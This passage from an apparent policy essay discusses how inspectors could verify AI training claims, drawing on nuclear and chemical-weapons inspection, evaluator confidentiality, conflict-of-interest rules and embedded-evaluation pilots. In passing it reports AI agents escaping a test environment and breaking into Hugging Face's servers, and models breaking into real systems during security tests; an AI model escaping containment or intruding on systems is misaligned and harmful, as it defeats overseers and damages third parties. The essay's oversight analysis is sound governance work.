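6. The device erases its measurements and the host keeps it, in case traces remain.

The inspector worries that the host has rigged the device's green light, and the host worries that the device contains a hidden memory chip. The inspector can never open the device again after step 4, so the random choice has to come before that step.

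A green light shows that the container holds enough plutonium of the right kind, but not that the plutonium is part of a warhead. Inspectors can get stronger evidence by comparing the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, for example because the inspector chose it at random from a deployed missile. To make this comparison, an ordinary information barrier would have to store a secret measurement of the template.

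### A comparison that never records the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a way to compare two warheads without recording their secret design. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead towards a bank of detectors, where the neutrons leave bubbles that can be counted without electronics, which could be tampered with. The counts alone would reveal the design much as an X-ray image would. The host country therefore gives each detector a secret starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every total to the same number.

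Suppose that number is 1,000, and that at one position a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through. The host starts that detector at 700:

700 + 300 = 1,000

If a fake lets 450 neutrons through at that position, the total is 1,150. Random variation in a count is about the square root of the count, here 32, so an excess of 150 is nearly five times that and is unlikely to be chance.

A cheating host could start the detector at 550 so that the fake also reached 1,000. To prevent this, the host must prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the template and which on the warhead in question. If the host doctored one set, there would be a 50% chance that the inspector used it on the fake. The chance of escaping detection in five rounds in a row is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

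When both warheads are genuine, every detector shows a total count of about 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted without measuring anything. The random variation also reveals nothing, provided the host's starting counts vary randomly in the same way as neutron counts. If the comparison fails, however, the totals reveal where the two objects differ.

The researchers tested the idea by computer simulation. In 2016, Philippe and colleagues tried it with real neutrons and could distinguish between arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. No treaty has yet used the method on warheads.

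### How far the comparison with warheads holds

An inspector has no template to check a training run against, because two honest developers would produce completely different rollouts, as would one developer that trained the same model twice with different random seeds. The inspector could re-execute part of a run and compare the result with the record, but a match would show only that the record is genuine, not that the run was permitted.

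The simpler green-light test applies better to AI training. A program could check every rollout for text that the model did not write and display only "pass" or "fail". Both governments could read the program's source code beforehand and test it on invented rollouts that break the rule, as nuclear inspectors test their device on known sources. They would still have to trust the computer it runs on, so they could run it in a secure enclave or in a facility that neither side controls.

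Records are also much easier to copy and alter than warheads, so Merkle roots are needed during training. Leaks are more serious too, because a copied set of training environments can be used at once, while someone who steals a measurement of a warhead still has to build one.

Evidence from a warhead is also more independent of the host than a rollout log, because the neutrons pass through the warhead itself, while the developer writes the log. The closest physical equivalents for AI training are power meters and network taps, which cannot identify agentic training. In both fields, inspectors also have to look for what the host has not declared.

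### Should governments classify training methods?

Supporters of classification argue that companies cannot protect their methods from foreign intelligence services without help. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic secrets need government-grade security, including intensive vetting of staff and work in secure rooms. Under classification, the law would require such measures and leakers could face prison. This would probably slow theft, especially of environments and large code libraries.

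Classification would protect short ideas less effectively, because competitors soon find them for themselves. An investigation for a top-secret clearance can take longer than the two to six months in which open-weight models have caught up with proprietary ones. By the time an inspector was allowed to read a classified method, rivals might already have found an equivalent. Companies would also lose the work of foreign researchers who could not get a clearance.

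Classification could also end independent inspection. The government would decide who received a clearance and could withdraw it from an inspector whose findings it disliked. American courts rarely question such decisions. The inspector would also need official permission to publish. A developer that sold its model in Europe might have to choose between risking a fine by withholding documents from the European Commission and committing a crime at home by handing them over.

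Congress could avoid much of this damage by restricting only specific items that would directly help an attacker, such as environments that reward a model for exploiting known software vulnerabilities. The same law could authorize inspectors in advance to share verdicts, Merkle roots and lists of runs with allies and treaty bodies. The fictional developer's programming tasks would then stay open to ordinary inspectors, unless some of those tasks trained the assistant to break into software.

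## Choosing, vetting and binding the inspectors

Whatever the law says about its records, the fictional developer still has to let somebody read its reward code and 300 of its rollouts, and that person must be able to tell whether the code ever passes a tool's output to the model before the reward. Anyone who can do this could also build a similar system for a competitor, so the most competent inspectors would also do the developer the most harm if they joined a rival.

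### Who could do the job

The table compares four kinds of inspector. The grades are judgements, and individual organisations will differ.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Security | Temptation to join or advise a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Mixed, because companies pay specialists more | Free of the developer, but open to political pressure | Strict rules, but central files attract hackers | Moderate, mostly through later jobs |
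| Non-profit evaluator | High | Good if developers don't fund it, though personal ties are common | Careful habits, small security teams | High, because staff move to and from AI companies |
| Commercial auditor | Strong on procedure, uneven on AI | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Large security departments, but many clients' secrets in one firm | High, because rivals may be clients |
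| International body | Would have to recruit from scratch | Free of any one company, but dependent on member states | Some staff may answer to their own governments | Low for commercial rivals, higher for rival states |

Political pressure on government staff is a practical concern. CAISSI is an independent division of the US Commerce Department that works on AI safety. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, November 2026) described a request that its officials report informally to a White House office. A developer that had quarrelled with the administration might then worry about who would learn what the inspectors found.

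Non-profit evaluators have a different problem, which is their ties to developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies. But one of the lead investigators of a security incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR also gets free use of some developers' models. None of this shows that METR's findings were biased, but a rival of OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably ask who would read the rival's files.

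Anthropic has chosen a commercial firm, Accenture, for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators will be staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation itself, although the company says that pooled or government funding would be better. Direct payment gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient if it hopes to keep the developer as a client.

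A firm with several clients can also make the same mistake with more than one of them. Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluator, ran tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems. The firm blamed the same flaw in its test environment for all three cases. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that it declined to say whether other clients were affected. This left outsiders unable to tell how widespread the problem was, although discretion about clients is normally a virtue in an auditor.

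Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. This would be the worst arrangement for inspecting training recipes, because it would give the records to the people most able to use them.

The fictional developer would probably do best with specialists from a non-profit or an audit firm, whom a government body appoints and pays from a levy on all developers. The specialists can read the code, and the developer can't reward them for a favourable verdict. They would also need much less access than an embedded evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's own assessors, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). That access makes sense for judging a model's overall risk, but an inspector with one question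 about tool calls doesn't need to sit in on research meetings.

### How METR keeps developers' secrets

METR has described its confidentiality system, as it stood in February 2026, in enough detail for others to copy. METR assigns every piece of information to one of six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember it. Nobody can share a document outside the organisation without first marking it for sharing.

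At the most restricted level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may know which developer made it or see what it writes. They give the model a random animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its maker "playful-panda lab", even in conversations where everyone knows the company's name. They also make a secret copy of METR's evaluation code for each project, because changes to the shared code could reveal what they are testing.

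New METR employees go through background and reference checks, then individual training in which a colleague plays an outsider asking sensitive questions. The training is useful because an honest answer can leak information by exclusion. If a researcher tells a friend that METR has no early access to models from two companies and then refuses to discuss a third, the friend has a good idea which model METR is testing. METR's list of easy mistakes also includes meeting titles that appear on the screens outside rooms, thin walls, and bets on public prediction markets. Staff log slips and near misses and review each one.

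The technical controls limit the damage if someone makes a mistake or steals a password:

- Staff log in with hardware-backed credentials that are hard to phish, and most services accept only approved devices.
- Work computers run only approved programs.
- Software checks a researcher's permission before showing a model's transcripts.
- A central system collects logs and looks for unusual access, and alerts that nobody resolves within 12 hours go to someone more senior.

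METR has outside experts test its security at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor judged the design of its controls at one point in time. For a Type II report, an auditor would have tested whether those controls worked over several months.

Most of the system would suit inspectors of training recipes. Its main limitation is that codenames and device controls no longer protect the recipe once an employee leaves, because the employee still remembers the reward code.

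### Two attacks on METR

In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In the first, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine in March. A flaw in the largely AI-written app silently switched off the login check and left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key (the password that lets a program use a paid model) and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that METR had received from the model's developer. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use huge amounts of credit, and the key had no spending limit.

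The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to confidential ones. METR's separation of projects therefore protected the confidential models, even though a staff member had put a work credential on a private machine.

The May incident came closer to revealing developers' secrets. Hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to unreleased models, probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. At the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool through its public website, and a bug in the tool could have let someone read unpublished evaluation results. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but somebody had mistakenly added transcripts from sensitive ones.

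An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR and its security consultants found no sign that the hackers, who had tried the tool in passing, had discovered the bug or read anything private. METR believes neither incident exposed its most sensitive class of data, which covers developers' architectures, training processes and internal incidents. It has since hired a head of security and moved its public websites to a separate system.

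The evidence comes from METR and a firm it hired, and it would not include an intruder who left no trace. Still, the account is unusually frank about errors and useful for designing an inspection. METR's labels and barriers failed in May because someone had filed a sensitive record in the wrong place. Inspectors can avoid that error by reading rollouts at the developer's office and leaving them there, so that they have no copies to misfile.

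### Watching the evaluators

By October 2026, AI companies were more worried about evaluators than about hackers. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that staff of embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). While negotiating publication rights, the companies and evaluators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

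A company observer can stop an inspector from photographing a screen or opening a file outside the agreed scope, but can't stop the inspector from remembering what they saw. An observer can also weaken an inspection by learning which records inspectors find suspicious and helping the company prepare for the next visit. Employees may also be less willing to talk honestly in front of a colleague who reports to management. The fictional developer's observer should therefore watch the handling of files, stay out of private interviews, and see the random sample only after the developer has committed to its records.

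The bar on working at two laboratories at once prevents the most obvious accident, in which an evaluator solves a problem at one laboratory with an idea seen at the other that week. But it still allows an evaluator to leave one laboratory on Friday and start at its rival on Monday. It also makes inspectors less experienced, because people who have seen several laboratories' records are better at noticing what is missing from one. If the bar covered evaluators' firms as well as individuals, a few leading laboratories could use up the supply of qualified evaluators.

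### The OpenAI dismissals

Inspectors also depend on company employees to find records and explain them. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed how exposed those employees can be. That July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation.

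About a month later OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules for handling information (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and said in a statement that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Early press accounts suggested that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

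The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. All three deny wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and they fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

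OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The three cases may also have little in common, since Wang's concerns an email account. OpenAI had been in a similar dispute before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it had dismissed two other researchers, one of them Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had shown to three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail.

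On either account, an employee who deals with inspectors has to judge what is too sensitive to share, and the employer may disagree afterwards. If OpenAI is right, a company's own contact person can leak more than any inspector. But if Korbak is right, other employees have learned that they can be fired for answering an inspector fully, and they will give the next inspector less complete answers.

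The fictional developer can reduce both risks by giving its contact person a written list of what to share and a lawyer who answers questions about unclear cases within a day, and by logging every document handed over. The law could also require a developer to notify the inspecting authority and give reasons before dismissing or reassigning the contact person. This rule should not protect someone who sends out files that are not on the list.

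### Rules borrowed from auditors, lawyers and nuclear inspectors

Financial auditors are subject to a cooling-off period, during which they may not take certain jobs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or any of its top financial officers worked on the firm's audit of that company during the preceding year. The rule puts the burden on the company, which would lose its auditor if it hired the person too soon.

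Congress wanted to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer. The rule does not stop an auditor from joining the client's competitor, which is the fictional developer's main worry. AI inspections need rules for both moves, because an inspector who joins the inspected company can also do damage. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle U.S. charges that included using confidential lists of the audits its regulator planned to examine. Former employees of the regulator had helped KPMG get the lists, and KPMG staff altered files before the inspectors arrived. A list of the rollouts due for inspection would be just as useful to an AI developer that had not yet committed to its records.

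Patent litigation offers a closer model for protecting secrets from rivals. American courts often let one company's outside experts read another's source code. The standard order of the federal court in San Francisco excludes experts who work for a competitor or expect to, and lets the code's owner object to an expert before that expert sees the code. An optional clause bars people who have read the code from drafting patents in the same field, the task where the secret would help most, for two years after the case ends. They can still do other work in the industry.

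In nuclear inspection, the inspected state can also refuse individual inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency proposes each inspector by name, and under its standard agreement the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. A state can also withdraw its consent later, as Iran did in September 2023. The agency's director said Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. The agency's board can consider repeated refusals that obstruct inspections, but it can't force a state to admit a particular person. An AI developer should have a weaker right. It could strike, say, three names from a list of twelve and give its reasons, after which the authority would draw the team at random from the other nine.

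Two other conflict-of-interest rules suit AI inspectors. American officials must step aside from matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating for a job, and auditors may not own shares in a company they audit. Many AI inspectors will have received shares from a former employer. An inspector who owns shares in one developer gains if a competitor fails an inspection, so the ban on owning shares should also cover competitors of the inspected company.

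A ban on everyone who has recently worked for an AI company would work poorly here, because few other people can read reward code. But people who distrust the industry may not accept its former staff as inspectors. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes a wider distrust that extends to safety advocates from deep inside AI companies. A reasonable compromise would bar former employees from inspecting their old company and its closest competitors for two years, and pair each of them with someone who has never worked for a developer.

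### When a secret leaks anyway

A developer can sue an inspector who misuses its trade secrets, but money may not repair the loss, because a rival that has learned a secret cannot forget it. A court can order the rival not to use the secret, but typically only for as long as the rival would have needed to discover it independently. If that is four months, the period will end long before a trial. The inspector probably couldn't pay the damages either, because even a few million dollars is more than most individuals and many small non-profits could pay.

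Proving who leaked a secret is harder still. Suppose a rival starts using a check against cheating very like the developer's. Before the inspection, the developer had put the chance that the rival would find the check independently at 30%, the chance that a departing employee would bring it at 10%, and the chance that an inspector would leak it at 1%. If only one of these happened, the probability that the inspector was responsible is

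1 / (30 + 10 + 1) ≈ 2%

These numbers are invented, but an honest inspector would face the same suspicion as a dishonest one, and a court would need much better evidence than the resemblance.

The developer can make leaks easier to trace by dividing the sample, so that three inspectors each read 100 different rollouts. If a task from one of those rollouts appears in a rival's training data, the access log shows which inspector read it. Marking each inspector's copy with small differences is also a common way to trace leaks, but it would conflict with the commitments because a changed rollout no longer matches its hash. Dividing the sample doesn't help trace leaks of the reward code, because at least two inspectors should read it in case one misses something.

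The contract can set damages in advance, such as $2 million for each leaked idea, so that the two sides don't have to argue about what the idea was worth. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove. Insurance can cover careless leaks, and an insurer may demand METR-style controls before selling a policy. But insurers usually won't pay for an insured person's own deliberate theft, and standard policies against employee theft often exclude trade secrets.

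A bond is money that the inspecting organisation deposits in advance and loses if its staff break the rules. It deters a leak only if

p × B > G

where *p* is the probability of proving the leak, *B* is the size of the bond and *G* is what the leaker stands to gain. If a rival would pay $2 million and the chance of proof is 10%, the bond has to exceed $20 million. Accenture could afford that, but a small non-profit could not, so large bonds would push out some of the most competent and independent candidates. The organisation would also lose the money while the employee kept the bribe.

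Inspectors who leak trade secrets can face criminal penalties personally. In the United States, the offence specific to federal officials doesn't cover most contractors, but the general law against trade secret theft applies to anyone and carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so this law won't deter careless talk. Inspectors from an international body might be immune from prosecution. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the head of the inspecting organisation can waive its staff's immunity, but the organisation itself is not liable for their breaches of confidentiality.

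### How long a ban on later jobs should last

Since a developer will rarely win its money back, preventing an inspector from joining a rival too soon is worth more than suing afterwards. But a ban loses value as the secrets age. Suppose the useful information in an inspector's memory loses half its value every four months, roughly the time that open-weight models have taken to catch up with proprietary ones. After *m* months, the remaining share is

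0.5^(m/4)

About 35% is left after six months, 13% after a year and less than 2% after two years. A ban therefore removes most of the risk in its first year and little more in its second.

The longer inspectors are barred from working at AI companies, the more pay they lose and the more their skills go out of date. A researcher who could earn far more at an AI company may accept a one-year ban but probably not a three-year one. Long bans would leave the work to people near retirement and people whom AI companies don't want to hire.

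A contract may not be enough to impose a ban of any length. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court struck down an agreement that barred an accountant from working for certain former clients for 18 months. Legislators would have to write the ban into the inspection law, preferably as a duty on developers not to hire recent inspectors, because developers have more to lose than individuals and are easier to check.

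The authority could make a one-year ban on joining a rival acceptable by paying departing inspectors their salary for that year. If it employed 20 inspectors at $400,000 a year and each stayed for three years, about seven would leave annually, and paying them would cost about $2.7 million a year. That is small compared with the billion dollars that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend. Only inspectors who had read reward code or rollouts would need the full year. Those who had seen only Merkle roots and compute totals could join a rival immediately.

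## Showing the recipe to inspectors on the developer's premises

Once the inspectors have signed their contracts, the fictional developer has to decide what to show them. Chemical companies have faced a similar decision since 1997, when the treaty banning chemical weapons took effect. Pesticide and nerve-agent factories can use much of the same equipment, so an inspector checking a plant for nerve agents may also learn how the company makes its pesticides. Under the treaty's managed access rules, the host may shield sensitive items but must offer another way to settle the inspector's question.

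### What a chemical plant may hide

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects plants that its member states have declared. A state that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. For challenge inspections, the verification annex of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lists ways for the host to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host may:

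- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computer systems
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the breakdown products of those chemicals
- ask the inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings to enter
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

Picking buildings this way is called random selective access. The host doesn't know which buildings the inspectors will choose, so it can't safely do forbidden work in any of them, yet the inspectors don't see most of the site.

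The host must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It must not use these protections to conceal a breach, and the inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also requires inspectors to work in the least intrusive way that still lets them finish the job on time, and it limits their report to facts relevant to compliance. The host may point out items that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Agreements for individual plants settle in advance which areas inspectors may enter, how they get access to records, and how the plant will store confidential information on site.

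Samples are the closest equivalent of rollouts, because both contain far more information than the inspector needs. Plant staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the host may keep duplicates. The inspectors analyse the samples on site where possible. A full analysis could reveal commercial or military secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, so the OPCW can run its instruments in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares each substance with a library of relevant chemicals and shows the inspectors only the matches.

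Several governments held trial inspections at civilian plants while negotiating the treaty. They mostly reported that inspectors could do their work without taking trade secrets away, if sensitive records stayed at the plant. But the host plants were cooperating, so the trials tested how well managed access protects secrets, not how well it catches cheating. The same is largely true of the thousands of routine industry inspections since 1997. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has used the strictest rules against a resisting host.

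### From the factory to the reading room

An AI developer can adapt most of this procedure. The visit should begin with an index of the records. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. The fictional developer's index would list every training run in the period, along with its dates, training stage, chip-hours, Merkle root and the types of record that exist for it. The index would identify runs by code numbers instead of names, since names can reveal what a failed experiment was about. The developer would mark the entries it considers sensitive and unrelated to tool calls.

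The inspectors then read the records they requested in a locked room, on the developer's own computers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists protections that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, escorts, logs of every file opened, and a ban on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. Using the developer's computers makes copying harder, but a dishonest developer could program them to display doctored files. The inspectors should therefore bring the Merkle roots on paper and recompute the hashes on a separate offline computer. They pick this computer at random from several that the developer has bought, and it never leaves the room.

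To check that the index is complete, the inspectors can use random selective access on the cluster's job records. The scheduling software keeps a log of which job used each chip in each hour. After the developer has committed to that log, the inspectors roll dice to choose 150 chip-hours from the past year and ask for the job record behind each. If an unlisted run used 2% of the year's chip-hours, the probability of hitting it at least once is

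1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The developer could still have disguised the run as an ordinary job, so the inspectors also need to compare each job record with the checkpoints and rollouts it should have produced.

Two inspectors read the code that handles the assistant's answers during training. They follow one answer from the model's last token to its score, looking for any path that could return text to the model. The developer may hide the code inside a function that catches cheating, as a chemical plant may cover a machine, if the inspectors can see the function's inputs and outputs. The hidden code could write to a file that the model reads later. To rule that out, the developer can run the function on an answer the inspectors invented while the inspectors watch which files it accesses.

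Inspectors need notes to defend their findings. They can write them by hand on numbered pages, which the developer reads before the pages leave the building. The confidentiality annex provides for turning a report's information into "less sensitive forms", and the developer could ask for the same treatment of the notes. A note that the grader "runs a fixed set of tests and returns one number" supports the verdict without listing the tests. The developer may not remove a fact the verdict depends on. If the two sides disagree about a page, they seal it in an envelope that both sign, and the developer keeps the envelope in a safe until the dispute is settled.

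Chiodo says auditors need access to people above all. The inspectors should interview the engineer who built the environments and the operator who runs the cluster, separately and without a manager present, and ask each to draw the steps by which an answer is scored. If the drawings differ, the inspectors know which files to open next. Interviewing also reduces how many records the developer must expose, because an engineer can often point to the 40 lines that matter in a repository of a million.

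### How much access the question requires

Charnock and colleagues grade outside evaluators' access on three scales: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels. At AL1, the evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs, and receives minimal information. AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, together with substantial information. At AL3, the evaluator can examine all the internals, fine-tune the model, and receive comprehensive information.

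Their scheme is meant for evaluators who want to know what a model can do. An inspector who wants to know how a developer trained the model needs a different kind of access, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Access | Could it reveal agentic reinforcement learning? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: queries and outputs | No, because a model can learn to use tools by imitation | Very little |
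| AL2: some internals, substantial information | Only if the information includes reward code or rollouts | Details of the architecture, such as its size |
| AL3: all internals, comprehensive information | Not from the weights, but yes from full training records | Potentially most of the recipe |
| Checkpoints from before and after each stage | It could show which stage changed the model's behaviour, which is grounds for suspicion | The model's abilities at each stage |
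| Reading room: reward code, tool connections and sampled rollouts | Yes, for the runs in the index | Any idea short enough to memorise |

The reading room lets the inspector answer their question directly and exposes much less of the recipe than AL3 does. The developer should therefore resist a law that simply requires "white-box access", and the inspecting authority shouldn't accept such access as a substitute for rollouts.

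Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, takes a similar approach to safety evaluations. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around claims that the developer states and the evaluators try to verify or falsify. Another Apollo post, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

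### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

The closest thing to a working example is a set of pilots that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised in September to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and access to its training procedures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee level" access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations and provides for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

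The nonprofit laboratory Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They may use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They may also read safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI supplies the devices and approves each member of the team. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will report which requests OpenAI declines.

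Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. One of the team's questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. In its description of the pilot, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI promises Apollo selected checkpoints, relevant training data and conversations with researchers. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents one employee's faulty memory from becoming a finding, but it also lets OpenAI hold back an inconvenient statement that no record confirms. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to attest.

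OpenAI intends to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR would be able to sample checkpoints, training rollouts and records from the monitoring system, and would choose what to look for within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

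None of this is employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

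However, METR's access would be more useful than an employee's badge for checking the fictional developer's claim, because training rollouts would show whether tool output had reached the model before its reward. The agreement covers only one run, so OpenAI's arrangement would not catch a violation in a smaller run. If OpenAI can let outsiders read rollouts from its largest run, other developers will also find it harder to make the common objection that rollouts are too secret for any outsider to see.

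### When a trade secret is an excuse

Suppose the fictional developer had lied and let its assistant run a compiler and read the errors before receiving a reward. The evidence would be in the code that connects the model to its environment. The developer could withhold that code as proprietary infrastructure, and that label might be accurate, because a file can contain both a trade secret and proof of a violation. The developer could also mark hundreds of harmless files as secret so that this one didn't stand out.

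An inspector therefore can't tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one by judging whether the secret is real. The duty to offer an alternative helps because honest developers can usually meet it and violators usually can't. Suppose that 5% of developers have broken the rule, and that half of those would refuse to show the decisive file, as would a tenth of the honest ones. These numbers are invented. After a refusal, the probability of a violation is

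(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 21%

This justifies closer inspection but not a penalty. Now suppose that nine in ten honest developers who refuse can offer a convincing alternative, but only one in ten violators who refuse can. The probability of a violation then falls to about 3% if the developer offers one and rises to about 70% if it doesn't.

The calculation works only if the alternative would give a different result for a violator. A signed statement from the chief executive fails this test because a dishonest developer could supply one just as easily. For the connecting code, the developer could cover everything except the lines that send text to the model, let a single inspector read the whole file, or run the code on invented answers while the inspectors record everything the model receives.

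Someone has to decide quickly whether an alternative is good enough. A challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension, so a host could win an argument about access by prolonging it. Nobody on site can overrule the host. The inspectors report what they could not see, and the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, reviews the report afterwards. In Transluce's pilot, disputes go to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may be adequate for a voluntary assessment, but in a compliance inspection the developer's own board shouldn't judge the developer's refusals.

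A better arrangement would be a referee with technical training, whom the authority and the developer choose before the inspection begins. A dispute could then take three days:

1. On refusing an item, the developer immediately gives the inspectors a salted hash of it and a written reason. The hash prevents the developer from cleaning up the file during the dispute.
2. The developer has 24 hours to propose an alternative.
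3. If the inspectors reject the alternative, the referee reads the item in the reading room and decides within 48 hours. The referee has to settle whether the item bears on the claim and whether the alternative would expose a violation.

If the developer loses and still refuses, the inspectors report the claim as unverified. The law could then withhold permission to sell the assistant until the developer proves its claim, without declaring that the developer broke the rule. Developers would reasonably worry that inspectors might use this threat to satisfy their curiosity, particularly in the week before a product launch. The referee should be able to reject irrelevant requests, and the authority should replace inspectors who make many of them.

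### What a human inspector adds

Inspectors can follow unexpected leads. Suppose an inspector reading the sampled rollouts notices that several prompts quote a compiler's error messages. A program that searches for text inserted after the model begins its answer would pass these rollouts, because the messages were in the prompt from the start. The inspector would ask where the messages came from, and might learn that the assistant had attempted the same tasks with tools in an earlier run that the index left out.

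Human inspectors are slower than programs, however, and they get tired and make friends with the people they inspect. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that seating auditors alongside a company's employees is likely to lead to "cultural capture". A visit of a week or two carries less of this risk than a permanent posting.

The bigger disadvantage is that a developer can't make an inspector forget the recipe, whereas it can erase a computer that has checked the recipe and displayed "pass". Inspectors should therefore read only the random sample, the connecting code and whatever a program flags when it searches the rollouts. Anything short enough to memorise should stay covered unless the verdict depends on it.

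## Running the check inside a secure enclave or a shared neutral facility

A program that searches the fictional developer's rollouts has to run on somebody's computer. If the developer controls it, the inspector can't be sure that the agreed program ran, but if the inspector controls it, the developer has handed over its records. One solution is to run the program on a chip that both sides trust. Another is to use a sealed room with several computers, where each side trusts only its own and no answer leaves the room unless every computer produces it.

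### How an enclave check works

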